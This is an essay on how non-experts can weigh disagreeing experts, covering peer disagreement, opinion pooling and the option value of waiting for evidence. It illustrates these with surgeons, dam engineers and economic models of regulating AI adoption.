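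In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects that calling such criteria "values" wrongly suggests that scientists are free to choose them. This matters to outsiders because, if one weighting leads to true theories more often than another, the hydrologists don't merely have different tastes. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey argues that good scientific norms are reliable means of reaching the truth, but he accepts that people still have to judge which norms are relevant and how much each matters. So there may be a correct weighting that nobody can prove to a colleague who uses a different one.

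In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) claims that people can argue productively only because they already agree on many things, including much about what would settle the argument. In a more serious breakdown, which he calls a *deep disagreement*, they dispute these background commitments too. Such disagreements, he writes, "undercut the conditions essential to arguing" (quoted in the *Introduction* to a later special issue of *Informal Logic* on the paper).

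Suppose a doctor relies on controlled trials, while a healer believes that every patient's illness is unique and that she can therefore learn nothing from trials of a standard treatment. If a trial finds that the healer's remedy has no benefit, the doctor will take the result as evidence against the remedy, but the healer will take it as evidence against trials, so more trials would not resolve their disagreement.

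How pessimistic this should make us depends on what Fogelin meant. According to Henderson's *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (2020), epistemologists have tended to take him to mean that some principles are by nature beyond rational argument, and scholars of argumentation that the two sides lack common ground. The second reading leaves more room for progress, because people who lack common ground on one matter can have plenty on another. The doctor and the healer might both accept that a patient who dies within the week was not cured, and for some diseases that would be enough to test the remedy.

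The two surgeons have far more in common than this. They agree about anatomy and most of medicine, and they can follow each other's reasoning. Their disagreement about how far to trust a scan over an examination by hand is closer to Kuhn's case than to Fogelin's. But the patient needs an answer before the surgeons can work out which of them is right.

### Can rivals rate each other fairly?

The surgeons know each other's work, so the patient might ask each how good the other is. Philosophers have debated how much to trust such ratings as part of a larger question about how far people should change their minds when an *epistemic peer* disagrees with them. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as reliable on the question as they are.

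The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a case where two people's reliability is easy to compare. Janice and Danny often get different answers to the same mathematics problems. When they do, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. The next time they disagree, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer unless one of them had some advantage on that problem. The record also shows that both may be wrong, which people choosing between two experts easily forget.

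Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that one should always give a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges of horse races disagree about which horse won. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right simply because the judgement was his, after a hundred such disagreements he would expect to have been right in about seventy. He would conclude that he was the better judge without checking any of the results, which Elga considers absurd.

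One objection to the equal weight view is that it would require people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial subject, since intelligent and informed people disagree about all of them. Elga answers with the case of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. He wants Ann to rate Beth's judgement on abortion while setting aside her own reasoning about it. But the two have also argued about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth expects the same of Ann for the same reason. Neither regards the other as a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require either of them to move towards the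 other's position.

David Christensen, who also thinks that people should move toward the views of peers who disagree with them, requires them to assess an opponent's reliability independently of the disputed reasoning. Without some such rule, anyone could dismiss an opponent just for disagreeing. But it is hard to know how much to set aside. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, her low opinion of Beth still depends on other views that Beth rejects. If she also sets aside her views about souls, infants and rights, she can judge Beth only by her intelligence and honesty, which are little help in deciding which of them is right.

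Elga's answer may let Ann keep her convictions, but it gives an outsider no reason to share her opinion of Beth. The same applies to experts who disagree on many linked questions. If the surgeon who trusts scans tells a patient that her colleague is unreliable because he keeps overruling scans, she is only restating the original disagreement. A novice can easily meet Christensen's demand, since she has no reasoning of her own to set aside, but she also has little else on which to base a judgment.

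King (2012), in *Disagreement*, doubts that people in real disputes can often recognise one another as peers. They would have to disagree about the same claim, have the same evidence, be equally good at responding to it, and have good reason to think that all of this was so. To show how demanding the second condition is, he imagines two philosophers who read the same books on free will, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking, which hardly anyone does. Some evidence also can't be passed on by description. The surgeon can tell his colleague what he felt when he pressed on the patient's abdomen, but she won't have felt it herself.

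If we relax the conditions for being peers so that more people qualify, small differences between them may matter. King imagines two detectives who share every clue except one, which only the first detective has and which proves the defendant's guilt. The first detective can reasonably keep his view even if the second disagrees, although the two are peers by the relaxed standard.

King still thinks it plausible that someone is not rational in keeping her belief if she knows of a dissenter and has no reason to think herself better placed to be right. For most experts, this challenge is more realistic than disagreement with an exact equal. The first surgeon can't meet it just by reading the scan again, because she needs some reason to think scans are the better guide in cases like this one.

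In *Persistent disagreement* (2010), Elgin asks what rivals should accept rather than what they should believe, since people can't believe at will. To accept a claim, in Cohen's sense, is to use it as a premise. Her example is two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out without descendants. If they stopped accepting either answer, they should presumably also stop accepting the disputed claims about Neanderthal tools, communities and resistance to disease, which would leave them few premises to reason with. Elgin thinks a field may learn more if both sides keep working from their own premises, as long as they are competent and the evidence is equivocal. She doesn't extend this tolerance to two people who know nothing about economics and disagree about whether Liberia's use of US currency weakens the dollar.

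She also disagrees with Elga about cases like Ann and Beth's, finding it implausible that people who disagree about many related issues can't be peers. Her account helps explain how two experts can disagree for years without either being irrational. But it relies on a field's ability to pursue both theories at once, whereas a patient must either have the operation tonight or wait. Her account also suggests a reason to discount experts' conviction. A scientist who has committed herself to a theory to see how far it will go may defend it more firmly than the evidence warrants, and an outsider may take her firmness as a sign that the theory is probably true.

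### What a non-expert can still find out

Goldman ends his paper with a mixed verdict, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem he posed. That may be good advice if solving it means always being able to pick the right expert. But someone with a deadline can still learn a good deal that affects what she should do.

The patient can check that the experts are answering the same question. King notes that even philosophers, who train themselves to spot ambiguities, often talk past each other. If one surgeon means that the appendix will rupture tonight, and the other means only that most inflammations like this subside, they may disagree less than she thought. She can also exclude some advisers, such as those who lack relevant training or hide a financial interest.

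Then she can trace where further opinions came from. Suppose a junior doctor and a radiologist both side with the first surgeon. If the junior doctor formed his opinion by listening to the surgeon, his agreement adds no evidence. The radiologist read the scan before she heard anyone's view, so her agreement makes it less likely that the surgeon misread it. But the second surgeon's objection is that scans like this one are misleading. A dozen more radiologists reading the same scan wouldn't answer that objection, because a misleading scan would mislead them too.

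The most useful question to ask each surgeon, before the blood test result arrives at ten, is what would change their mind. If both name the same result, they share a criterion after all, and the test may settle the matter. If the first surgeon says no blood test could outweigh the scan, the patient knows the result won't bring them to agree, although it may still tell her something. An expert who can't name anything that would change his mind may still be right, but his confidence gives her less to go on because she can't tell what evidence it depends on.

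She may still have two competent, disinterested surgeons with equally good records who trust different kinds of evidence. Goldman's five checks would then favour neither, and it would be a mistake to choose between them by how confident they seem. She has to take both estimates, 0.6 and 0.1, seriously.

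## Why not average the experts' probabilities?

The patient could average her surgeons' estimates. The average of 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so she would have the operation. Averaging is easy and seems fair to both surgeons, and philosophers and statisticians have made serious arguments for it.

### The equal weight view and linear pooling

One argument for averaging comes from Elga's equal weight view, that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. So if one peer has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other has 0.3, both should move to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* gives the standard example, taken from Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now treat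 the two answers as about equally likely. They should average their confidence in each answer rather than average the answers to get $44, which neither of them believes.

Thomas Kelly once objected that a peer's belief only reflects the evidence behind it, so someone who has already weighed that evidence would count it twice by counting the belief as well. Even if this is a good reason for the surgeons to keep their own estimates, it doesn't apply to the patient, because she hasn't weighed the scan or the examination herself.

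She can combine the surgeons' opinions by *linear pooling*, which is a weighted arithmetic average. If *n* experts give a claim *X* the probabilities P₁(*X*) to Pₙ(*X*), the pooled probability is

P(*X*) = *w*₁P₁(*X*) + *w*₂P₂(*X*) + … + *w*ₙPₙ(*X*)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be gone by 2030 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5. If the third expert does not work directly on polio and gets a weight of only one fifth, while the others get two fifths each, it is 0.46.

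The patient doesn't need exact weights. If she gives the first surgeon a weight of *w*, the pooled probability of a rupture is 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which is above 0.25 whenever *w* is above 0.3. Averaging therefore favours the operation unless she gives the second surgeon at least 70% of the weight.

### When an average beats the people in it

Three people at a fair guess that a prize marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it turns out to weigh 91. In this example from Elkin and Pettigrew, the squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. The average guess is 95.7, and its squared error is only 21.8. The difference is exactly the spread of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from the average guess. This holds for any guesses and any true value:

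squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is positive whenever people disagree, so by this measure the average does better than the expected result of picking one guesser at random. Equal-weight averaging is the only method of combining guesses that guarantees this.

The same formula applies to probabilities if we count the truth as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

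| | First surgeon (0.6) | Second surgeon (0.1) | Mean of the two errors | Error of the average (0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error if the appendix ruptures | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.485 | 0.4225 |
| Squared error if it does not | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.1225 |

Whatever happens to her appendix, the patient does 0.0625 better with the average of the surgeons' probabilities than she could expect to do by choosing a surgeon with a coin toss.

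This guarantee is modest. Two of the three people at the fair came closer to the marrow's weight than the average did. All three guessed too high, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Averaging helps most when people make mistakes in different directions. Anyone who can identify the better judges should be able to improve on equal weights.

### Weighting experts by their test results

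Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method for weighting experts' answers, which Colson and Cooke describe in *Expert Elicitation*. The experts answer the client's questions, whose answers nobody knows, and calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers can check. The organisers score the experts on the calibration questions and use the scores as weights when they combine the answers to the client's questions.

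Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the weights depend on two scores. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy. If an expert gives twenty ranges and says she is 90% sure of each, about eighteen should contain the true value. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could easily be right about the height of a flood by saying it will be between zero and a hundred metres.

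The test is worth giving. In 33 applications between 2006 and early 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of these studies when they judged both methods on the same questions they had used to set the weights. That comparison favors performance weighting, which did less well when they set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The 32 wins therefore overstate the advantage a client should expect on a new question.

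Cooke's method also needs test questions whose answers can be checked, and experts who accept that their scores show who deserves more weight. If the hospital tested the surgeons on twenty old scans, the second surgeon could object that he never claimed to be good at reading scans. A fairer test would use past patients for whom the hospital had kept both the scan and the physical examination notes. For an event that has never happened, someone also has to argue that skill at the test questions carries over to predicting it, and the experts may disagree about that too.

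### Ten per cent or less than two?

Suppose the mayor of the village below the cracked dam asks two engineers how likely the dam is to collapse within ten years. One says 20% and the other says 0.1%. The arithmetic average of their estimates is about 10%.

She could take a geometric average of the odds instead. The first engineer's odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the second's are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

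√(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0158

Odds of 0.0158 to 1 are a probability of about 1.6%. If the mayor would evacuate the village at a probability of 5%, she will evacuate it after one calculation and not after the other, even though both use the same engineers' estimates and weight them equally.

The two averages differ so much because the arithmetic one barely changes with differences between very small probabilities. If the second engineer changed his estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic average would still be about 10%, while the geometric one would fall to 0.05%. Geometric averaging has the opposite fault of being too sensitive to very small probabilities. If he put the probability of collapse at zero, the geometric average would be zero whatever his colleague thought.

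There is no neutral way to choose between the arithmetic and geometric averages. Suppose the mayor wants the probability with the smallest total distance from the two engineers' opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew report that she gets the arithmetic average if she measures distance by squared differences, and the geometric average if she uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on the logarithms of ratios. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way to determine what the evidence supports. For that purpose they prefer geometric or multiplicative pooling, depending partly on the information behind the experts' opinions. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities without taking a root.

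In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident that a certain dose is right for a patient, then learns that an equally good colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, which seems absurd when her colleague has just agreed with her. If they started with even odds and reached their opinions from separate evidence, she should multiply the odds, 97/3 and 96/4, which gives 776 to 1, or 99.9%. If they only read the same chart, her confidence should hardly change. She can't tell from the two percentages alone which case she is in.

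### Two pumps

The village also has two flood pumps. Both engineers think the pumps fail independently, so learning that one had failed would not change either engineer's estimate for the other pump. The first engineer puts each pump's probability of failing in the next storm at 0.2, and the second puts it at 0.8.

| | First pump fails | Second pump fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
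| Second engineer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

If the pumps were independent and each had a 0.5 probability of failing, the probability that both fail would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, but the mayor's average is 0.34. The engineers agreed that the pumps were independent, and the mayor lost that agreement by averaging their opinions.

A group that overlooks this can lose money. Suppose it considers a bet that pays £100 if both pumps fail. If it averages the experts' probabilities for each pump and still assumes the failures are independent, it will consider £25 a fair price. If it averages the experts' probabilities that both pumps fail, it will consider £34 fair. Someone can buy the bet from the group for £25, sell it back for £34, and make £9 whether or not the pumps fail.

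The result also depends on whether the mayor averages before or after she learns something new. Suppose the first pump fails in the storm. If she has already averaged the engineers' opinions, she divides 0.34 by 0.5 and gets a probability of 0.68 that the second pump will fail. If she waits and asks the engineers again after the failure, they still say 0.2 and 0.8, because neither thinks the first failure has any bearing on the second pump, and she gets an average of 0.5.

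The higher figure makes sense if the mayor thinks that one of the engineers has the right probabilities but doesn't know which. When the first pump fails, the second engineer looks more likely to be right, because he gave the failure four times the probability his colleague did. The mayor should therefore change the weights from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. The new weighted average is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the order no longer matters. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proved that this adjustment always works. On this reading, the mayor can also reasonably treat the pumps as linked, because one failure is evidence about which engineer is right, and so about the other pump.

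This seems to me a good defence of averaging for someone in the mayor's position, but only if she is willing to keep changing the weights. It doesn't help anyone who has to summarise what a group of experts thinks. For example, an official who reports that "the engineers put the chance of a double failure at 34%, and think one failure makes the other more likely" has described a view that neither engineer holds.

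Geometric pooling gives a better result for the pumps. Applied to the four combinations of failing and working, it gives each a probability of 0.25, so the pumps stay independent and the mayor gets 0.5 in either order. The order never matters with geometric pooling, but the result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give a dry day a probability of one half and disagree only about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If we pool their opinions on "rain" and "no rain", the chance of a dry day stays at one half. If we pool their opinions on "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", the chance of a dry day rises slightly, even though both forecasters agreed on it.

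### Must an official consider every expert?

Martin Peterson has a more general worry that combined probabilities may seem more precise than the evidence is. He raises it in connection with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. Peterson (2007), in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, argues that the principle fails as a rule for choosing actions but can still guide belief. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects some premises of the argument against using it for action. But Peterson has a point about the importance of belief. In 1999, he says, officials at the Swedish drug regulator decided to believe that an international study of two blood disorders was not relevant to Swedes, and that belief settled their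 regulatory decision.

Peterson's *ecumenical principle* requires a precautionary appraisal to consider the views of all experts, and not only those of the most prominent. He turns this into three rules about what a decision-maker may believe:

- believing a claim is obligatory if and only if every expert believes it;
- believing it is permissible if and only if at least some experts believe it;
- believing it is forbidden if and only if no expert believes it.

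Suppose the first surgeon believes outright that the appendix will rupture and the second believes outright that it will not. Under the second rule, the patient may adopt either belief, but she cannot consistently hold both.

Lee Elkin objects that an official could use this rule to side with the most influential experts and ignore the rest, which is what the ecumenical principle was supposed to prevent. Peterson could answer that an official can consider a view carefully and still reject it. That would make the rules consistent, but they still wouldn't limit the official's reasons for choosing a side. For example, they would allow Clifford's shipowner to consult two shipwrights and believe the one whose advice saved him the cost of an overhaul.

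Some people would remove this freedom by telling officials which side to take. According to a review of Nikil Mukerji and Adriano Mannino's *Covid-19: Was in der Krise zählt* (2020), they propose that following a minority of experts can be rational under certain conditions of risk. The reviewer contrasts this with the philosopher Hans Jonas's older practical rule to listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. Mukerji and Mannino seem to want a rule for belief, although the reviewer finds that their wording varies. Jonas's version is easier to defend, because an official can accept the minority's warning as a premise for action, and prepare for what it fears, without believing that the minority is right.

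### Keeping all the probabilities

Elkin also objects that Peterson's rules ignore how confident the experts are. He thinks officials can use probabilities without false precision if they don't insist on a single one. In his example, two equally reliable medical experts have credences of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment reduces the symptoms of Covid-19. Their average is 0.6, but two experts who agreed on 0.6 would have the same average, so an official who sees only that number can't tell whether the experts disagreed. She may also conclude that the evidence favours the treatment, even though one of the experts thinks it probably doesn't work.

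Elkin proposes that she keep both numbers, so that her opinion is a *set of probabilities*, {0.3, 0.9}. She does not have to choose a side, which Peterson's rules would require, and she does not claim a precision that her experts lack.

Keeping both engineers' complete opinions also deals with the pumps. The pumps are independent in each opinion, and the mayor's probabilities for a double failure are {0.04, 0.64}. When the first pump fails, she updates each opinion separately, and her probabilities that the second will fail are {0.2, 0.8}, the same as if she had asked the engineers again. This works only if she keeps just the two opinions. If she fills in the whole range between them, as some philosophers recommend, she includes the averages, in which the pumps are not independent.

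*Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin 2021) gives a further argument against averaging, based on betting. Suppose the two medical experts form a group and trade a bet that pays £1 if the treatment works. At the average price of 60p, the first expert regrets buying the bet, because he thinks it is worth only 30p, and the second regrets selling it, because she thinks it is worth 90p. A group that keeps both probabilities will buy only at 30p or less and sell only at 90p or more, so neither member regrets a trade. At any price in between, the group does nothing. That may be fine for gamblers, who can decline a bet, but the patient must either have the treatment or go without it.

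Another drawback is that one extreme expert can greatly widen the set. Suppose a hundred experts give a claim a probability of 0.35 and one more gives it 0.99. The average rises only to about 0.36, but the set grows from 0.35 alone to 0.35 and 0.99. It would contain the same two values if a hundred experts had given 0.99 and only one had given 0.35. An expert who knows that an official will keep every opinion can deliberately exaggerate. Elkin and Pettigrew admit this weakness and add that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to give some members of a set less weight than others.

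With a set, the mayor therefore still has to decide whom to trust, because she must choose which experts to include. She has to either fully include an expert she doubts or leave him out, whereas with an average she could give him a small weight and limit the damage if she has misjudged him. If she leaves out everyone with unusual views, the set will be narrow and reflect her own choice of experts. It would be better to judge experts by their competence, honesty and interests before she hears their numbers, though she may not get the chance.

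The patient has no difficulty deciding whose probabilities to include, since both her surgeons are competent and honest. Her set is {0.1, 0.6}, and her threshold lies between the two numbers. Averaging gave her an answer only because she assumed that the surgeons deserved similar weight. If she keeps the set without that assumption, she still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

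## When is waiting for more evidence a choice in itself?

The patient may not need such a rule yet. While she can safely wait for her blood test, delay is a real third option. But if the laboratory can't report before dawn, waiting for the result amounts to taking the second surgeon's advice, and she is in the same position as James's hesitating suitor.

Before agreeing to wait, the patient should therefore ask whether the test could change her decision, whether the result will come in time, how much pain and risk the wait will involve, and whether her appendix will stay the same in the meantime.

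Waiting for more evidence can be the riskier choice when people are already exposed to the possible danger. If experts disagree about whether a dam will fail, a mayor who delays an evacuation leaves the villagers below it at risk. Waiting is more cautious when a company has yet to release a new product, because nobody is exposed to it in the meantime.

### A product that may be dangerous

Suppose a company has a product that will bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not. The loss includes the harm to customers, which the company treats as its own. The probability that the product is dangerous is 5%, so releasing it today has an expected value of

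0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The company could commission a study first, but the delay would cost it 1. If the study is certain to show whether the product is safe, the company will release it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5. If the study reveals nothing, the company will release the product anyway, so waiting is worth only 3.5, which is 1 less than releasing the product immediately.

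Most studies fall somewhere between. Suppose this one detects a dangerous product with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 100 − 1 = 3.5 + 5*d*

This is more than 4.5 when *d* is above 0.2, so the study is worth waiting for even if it misses three out of four dangerous products. Even such an unreliable study is worthwhile because releasing a dangerous product would do so much damage. The study has a probability of 0.05*d* of detecting a dangerous product and preventing a loss of 100, so it saves 5*d* on average. If the delay cost more than 5, even a perfect study would not be worth waiting for. The same would be true of any study if the company had already decided to ignore the result.

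### Option value

*Option value* is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the example, a perfect study gives an option value of 5, the difference between waiting with full learning (8.5) and waiting with none (3.5).

The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), and to a similar result that Claude Henry published the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it if it is preserved. If the owners wait and learn that few people value it, they can still develop it, but once they develop it they can't restore it, even if they learn that it was worth preserving. Preservation therefore has an extra value, often called *quasi-option value* by economists, because it lets the owners act on what they learn.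 This value exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

Option value strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step, but the losses from delay can still outweigh it. Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". If the owners could learn what they needed only by developing a small part of the land, they would not learn it by leaving all of it alone.

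### A rival who may not wait

So far, the company could assume that nothing would change while it waited. Now suppose that a rival may release the same product during the study. A release by the rival would cause the same harm if the product is dangerous, and the company would gain nothing because the rival would have taken the market. The company still counts the harm as a loss, so a release by the rival is worth −5 to it, or −6 including the loss from the delay. If the company releases first, the rival makes no difference.

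Let *r* be the probability that the rival releases the product during the study. Waiting for a perfect study is then worth

8.5 × (1 − *r*) − 6*r* = 8.5 − 14.5*r*

This is more than the 4.5 from releasing today only if *r* is below about 28%. If the study detects half of dangerous products, *r* has to be below 12.5%.

The answer is different for an official who counts everyone's gains. She doesn't mind which firm sells a safe product, so to her a release by the rival is worth 4.5, less 1 for the wasted delay. Waiting for a perfect study is then worth 8.5 − 5*r*, and is the better choice if *r* is below 80%. If *r* is 50%, the company does better by releasing today, but the public would do better if the company waited. The rival can make the same calculation about the company, and each has a reason to hurry if it expects the other to. An agreement to wait would help them both if each could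 check that the other was keeping to it.

### Losses on both sides

Irreversible harm is a reason to wait. If the company could withdraw the product at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 20, releasing it today would be worth 9.5 − 1, or 8.5, the same as waiting for a perfect study. If the loss were smaller than 20, releasing the product immediately and monitoring the results would be better than waiting.

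But delay can also permanently destroy benefits. If a new drug turns out to be safe, approving it a year late does nothing for patients who died during that year. Now suppose the company has no rival, but the only factory able to make the product may close during the study. Waiting for a perfect study is then worthwhile only if the probability of closure is below about 42%. This limit is higher than the 28% for the rival because if the factory closes, the company loses its gain but customers aren't harmed.

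Precautions can be irreversible too. A power station that installs expensive filters can't recover the money if its smoke turns out to be harmless. The OECD notes that the costs of an investment or policy may be irreversible, as well as the benefits lost, and mentions fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to other uses. Economists have found a similar option value in business investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how it relates to environmental option value. So option value may be a reason to postpone the filters as well as the pollution. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar dilemma over advanced AI. Governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to govern AI if they act too late. When either course may be irreversible, decision-makers have to compare what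 each would destroy and how likely they are to regret it.

### When expected learning favours less caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to be more careful now. In their model, a society consumes a useful but possibly toxic substance in two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn more about how toxic it is. Any harm comes in the second period, in proportion to how much of the substance has accumulated. Early consumption therefore restricts later choices, as developing a wilderness does, and also adds directly to the later harm.

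Expecting better information has two opposite effects on how much society consumes now. Society can adjust to what scientists find, so it expects to be better off later and has less reason to sacrifice now. But its later consumption will depend on those findings, which makes the future less predictable, and people who save more when the future is uncertain will consume less now.

The balance between these effects depends on the utility function *v*, which gives the value of each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly they save when the future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of harm, better information reduces early consumption if and only if

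*P* ≥ 2*A*

For a common family of utility functions, *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x*, where *x* is consumption and the constant γ is relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes γ ≤ 1, and the two effects cancel when γ is exactly 1. Societies with γ above 1 should consume *more* of the substance now if they expect better information.

Gollier and colleagues also worked through a numerical example where society might be unable to remove the substance faster than it decays. With γ at 0.5, moving from no information to the best information they considered cut ideal early consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 with that limit on removal. With γ at 2, better information increased early consumption if removal was unlimited, but could raise or lower it if removal was limited, depending on how much information was already coming. The result is hard to apply because it depends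 on γ, and estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

Other things being equal, irreversibility still favours caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. But an official who says only that "we will know more in ten years" has given no reason either to restrict a substance now or to leave it alone.

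### A technology that may prove disastrous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea of waiting and learning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. They had generative AI in mind, and wrote after some experts had called for a pause in its development. They ask how quickly a planner who cares about average outcomes should let each sector switch from an old technology to a new one, and they make four main assumptions:

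- the new technology improves faster than the old one;
- it may lead to a disaster, and the damage grows with its capabilities;
- some sectors that are using it when disaster strikes can never switch back;
- society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

Let μ be the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. As long as nothing bad happens, μ falls at the rate

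dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once the immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half of the sectors using it would be stuck, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Ideally, adoption starts slowly and speeds up as society becomes more confident. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, the last sectors switch after about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6%, but only after almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%.

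Under the formula, a better technology should spread more slowly because a stuck sector suffers damage forever, and that damage grows as fast as the technology. In the most vulnerable sector, the total loss at the start is worth about 336 years of current output when the technology grows by 2.6%, and about 2,050 years when it grows by 3.8%. Future gains also grow faster, but society can still collect most of them after a short delay.

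These figures depend heavily on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector that switches in the first year gains nothing by it, and even after ten years of growth at 2.6% the new technology is only about 6% better. The second is that nobody ever finds a way to free the stuck sectors or reduce the damage. If people could repair the harm within a decade, the losses would be much smaller and the planner could move faster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth makes faster adoption best. They also warn that the right values for the model are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

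A more robust result is that private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs by sector could correct this, but officials might not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can also help. It lets firms use the technology freely where it can do little harm but bars them from using it in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

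### What if people learn only by using it?

In the model, society would learn just as much if no sector adopted the technology. The economist Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only when people use a technology, and that this can reverse the advice.

Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 in each of two years, but there is a 30% chance that it also does harm of 4 a year. Its expected value in a single year is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so without learning nobody should adopt it. But if one year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, the second year is worth 0.7, because they continue only if the technology is safe. The total is then 0.5, so they should accept an expected loss in the first year to learn whether the technology is harmful. If they couldn't stop, the total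 would be −0.4.

Gans compares how much of a technology a planner should adopt in the first period with and without the chance to learn. Here, an optimist is a planner who would adopt the technology even if she could never learn more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | Learning requires use | Learning requires only time |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | More early adoption | No change |
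| Adoption is irreversible | Less for an optimist, sometimes more for a pessimist | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans is right that the two kinds of learning lead to different policies, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something. Which kind of learning applies depends on the harm. Laboratories can test drugs and building materials, as Gans notes, but they can't easily show how millions of students will respond to AI that writes their essays. But learning by use works poorly when small trials look harmless and the first clear sign of danger is a disaster.

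*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. It recommends capping how far a firm may expand a technology in each period, with the regulator raising the cap as favourable evidence comes in. In their model, the firm may know more than the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. If even such a firm goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits everyone. The cap therefore guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows. The paper leaves open how high the cap should be and who should set it.

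They also mention that delay can help even when nobody learns anything from it, because the situation can improve in the meantime. For example, people may make a dangerous technology safer by developing a vaccine or passing laws.

### Agreeing to wait

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the firm start with the same probability of danger, which experts who disagree don't. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for different expectations about the risks. They propose that a regulator first choose between permitting immediate release and requiring a limited trial, then decide after any trial whether to release the system or withdraw it.

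People who disagree about a risk can still agree to study it. In the example of the company's product, without the rival, suppose one expert puts the probability of danger at 2% and another at 40%. The first values immediate release at 7.8 and the second at −34, so without a study, the first would release the product today and the second would never release it. But the first values waiting for a perfect study at 8.8 and the second values it at 5, so both prefer to wait. So would anyone whose probability of danger is between 1% and 90%.

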